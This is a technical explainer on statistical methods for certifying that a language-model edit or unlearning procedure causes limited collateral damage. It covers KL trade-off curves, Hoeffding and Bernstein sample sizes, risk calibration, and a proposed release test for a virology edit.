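A single damage score isn't enough to compare two methods if one of them also changed the target more. Researchers can instead plot a trade-off curve for each method by running it at several strengths and measuring success on the target against off-target KL divergence. One method is better than another if it has more success at the same divergence.

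In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) drew such curves for a model with 67 million weights. They had split its weight matrices into simple parts and found one that was active mainly at the start of text emoticons. They changed what this part writes into the model's activations so that the model completed emoticons with the letter "o", as in a surprised face. They compared this manual edit with LoRA training that had a KL penalty on the surrounding text.

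Bushnaq and colleagues measured KL divergence on the 20 tokens either side of each emoticon, and separately on text from the whole dataset. LoRA trained on 10 examples did better than the manual edit on the surrounding tokens but worse on the whole dataset. With 947 examples, it did better on both. Measuring only the nearby text, where LoRA's penalty applied, would have missed the wider damage from training on 10 examples. The researchers call their example cherry-picked, so it's a better illustration of how to compare edits than of how well manual editing works.

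### How many prompts a bound requires

Suppose a developer draws prompts at random from real traffic, and an edit causes failures on a share $p$ of that traffic. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. For $p=1\%$ and $n=300$, this is 4.9%, so if 300 prompts produce no failures, the developer can state an upper bound on $p$ of about 1% with 95% confidence. With no failures, the bound is roughly $3/n$, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 prompts. One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

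Most edits change at least a few answers on neighbouring topics, so there the developer needs a bound on the average change. Give each question a score of $-1$ if a right answer became wrong, $+1$ if a wrong answer became right, and 0 otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of the true average being lower than the observed average by $t$ or more is at most

$$e^{-nt^2/2}.$$

To bound 20 topics at once with 95% confidence, the developer can allow each topic a 0.25% chance of error. For a margin of 2 points, this requires

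$$n=\frac{2\ln 400}{0.02^2}\approx 30{,}000$$

questions per topic, or 600,000 in total. Limiting the error in both directions takes about 33,000 per topic. Even then, the developer can only rule out a 2-point fall if the observed average hasn't fallen at all. If it has fallen by 1 point, only 1 point of margin remains, and the test needs four times as many questions.

Hoeffding's inequality needs so many questions because it allows for the worst case, in which the edit changes every answer, half for the better and half for the worse. Real edits usually leave most answers unchanged, so the scores vary much less, and intervals based on the variance can need fewer questions. The table shows how many they need per topic for the same 2-point margin, assuming that gains and losses balance. The empirical Bernstein bound holds for any sample size, while the normal interval is an approximation that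 can fail when very few answers change.

| Answers changed | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Normal interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 30,000 | 3,800 | 790 |
| 10% | 30,000 | 6,100 | 2,000 |
| 30% | 30,000 | 13,000 | 5,900 |

These savings depend on asking both models the same questions, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. If two models are each right 60% of the time and the developer tests them on different questions, the variance of the difference is 0.48. If the questions are the same and 4% of answers change, the variance is 0.04, so the paired test needs a twelfth as many questions per model.

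A developer who will release the edit only if all 20 topics pass doesn't need to divide the 5% among them. A harmful edit can be released only if the topic it damaged passes, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other topics there are. Hoeffding's requirement then drops to about 15,000 questions per topic. The developer still needs to divide the 5% to publish a separate bound for each topic.

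### What breaks these bounds

The calculations assume that each question is an independent draw from the population the claim is about. Asking 100 questions ten times each produces 1,000 answers but may provide little more evidence than asking each question once. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, cites a finding that standard errors can be more than three times larger after accounting for such repetition. Narrowing an interval to a third of its width takes nine times as much data. Paraphrases cause the same problem, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples each question together with all its paraphrases.

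A bound also stops applying when the prompts change. Suppose the edited model passes on all 300 sampled prompts, which supports a failure rate below 1%, but 5% of next month's traffic comes from new users whose prompts are unlike any in the sample. The model could fail on all of those prompts, so the overall failure rate could be almost 6%.

Reusing test prompts to tune the edit also makes a bad setting more likely to pass. A setting that fails on 1% of traffic has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 prompts in a test. If a developer tries 20 such settings and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Results on the same prompts tend to be correlated, which lowers this figure, but the developer still needs either new prompts or a correction for the number of settings tried.

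Random samples are least useful for rare, severe failures. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 prompts without a failure. A search like Ko and colleagues' can find such failures with far fewer prompts, but it doesn't estimate how often they happen, and finding none may only mean that the search was weak. A developer therefore needs both random sampling and a search.

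### Calibrating an edit to a risk limit

*Learn then Test* (2021) provides a general procedure for choosing among several settings while keeping the bound valid. The developer starts by assuming that each setting exceeds the allowed risk, then tests that assumption on calibration data, correcting for the number of tests. The developer can choose any setting for which the test rejects the assumption.

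For a failure limit $\alpha$ and an observed failure rate $\hat Q$ below it on $m$ prompts, *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives the p-value

$$e^{-2m(\alpha-\hat Q)^2}.$$

Suppose a developer compares ten retain weights using 3,000 prompts and a failure rate limit of 5%. Because the developer could release any of the ten settings, the allowed 5% chance of error has to be divided by ten, so a weight passes only if its p-value is at most 0.005. A weight with a 2% failure rate passes, with a p-value of 0.0045, but one with a 3% failure rate does not, with a p-value of 0.09.

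Goh, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *FROC*, apply a related idea to unlearning in language models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They combine insufficient forgetting and lost ability into one risk score, then look for settings that keep it below a limit. They rightly call this limit a risk budget rather than a formal guarantee, because their formula requires scores between 0 and 1 and their score can exceed 1. In their experiments, accuracy on the text meant to be forgotten also fell as the risk score rose, so the settings with the lowest risk scores had forgotten the least.

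Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, propose keeping the requirements for retained and forgotten inputs separate. The edited model should give acceptable outputs on at least a share $1-\alpha$ of retained inputs and fail on at least a share $\beta$ of forgotten ones. They suggest using Learn then Test to certify this, but acknowledge that the guarantee can fail if people deliberately probe the forgotten material. Neither this position paper nor *FROC* certifies a limit on damage to neighbouring knowledge in an edited language model.

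### A release test for one edit

For the virology edit, a release test could compare the edited model with the original on the same prompts, using a written specification to decide which changes count as damage. The developer would choose 20 neighbouring topics before the edit. Some should be subjects users need, such as introductory virology and immunology, and others the topics whose activations are closest to those of the forget set. None of the test questions may appear in the retain set or be used to choose settings.

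The developer also sets a stopping rule, such as testing at most three candidate edits. If a harmful edit had a 5% chance of passing each time, three independent attempts would give a 14% chance of releasing one. Lowering that chance to 1.7% per candidate keeps the total at about 5%. The developer tests each candidate on new prompts and doesn't look at the results until the test is complete.

The following sizes and limits are a starting point. The last column shows the result a candidate needs to keep the confidence interval within the limit, assuming the edit changes 10% of answers on neighbouring topics and 3% of responses in the safety tests.

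| Check | Prompts per candidate | Limit | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 1,200 | Accuracy below 35% | At most 32% |
| Each neighbouring topic | 900 | Fall of less than 5 points | Fall of at most 2.7 points |
| Harmful requests of all kinds | 1,500 | Rise in unsafe answers of less than 2 points | Rise of at most 1 point |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 1,500 | Rise in refusals of less than 2 points | Rise of at most 1 point |
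| Random traffic | 4,100 | Severe failures below 0.1% | None |

With 900 questions per topic, an edit that causes no average loss has about a 90% chance of passing in all 20 topics. A 2-point limit would require about 5,500 questions per topic, which may be more than anyone can write and check. The 5-point limit would still reject an edit like the one to Zephyr for its damage to virology. That edit's loss of just under 5 points in college biology would also usually fail, because the measured loss must be well below the limit to pass.

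The edited model should write full answers to some of the questions in every group, under the same conditions as users will have. The developer has to define severe failures in advance, for example as gibberish or dangerous advice that the original model didn't give. If a judge model misses one severe failure in five, finding no severe failures in random traffic supports an upper limit of 0.125% on the severe failure rate, instead of 0.1%.

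Before testing any candidate edit, the developer should confirm that the procedure finds no damage when comparing two sets of answers from the original model, and then that it rejects an edit known to be harmful. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a similar comparison of a model with itself.

The developer then searches for both failed questions and changes in free text, with a budget fixed in advance. Any severe failure that a person confirms blocks the release, regardless of the average scores. A missing test also blocks it, since Xu and colleagues treat a claim with missing tests as unsupported. If all three candidates fail, the developer either keeps the original model or publishes a revised specification before starting again.

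A pass applies only to the exact weights tested. Repeating the edit with another random seed produces a different model, and safety results can vary a lot between seeds. Later fine-tuning also requires a new test. If the model stays the same but its users change, the developer can repeat the random-traffic check each month with new prompts.
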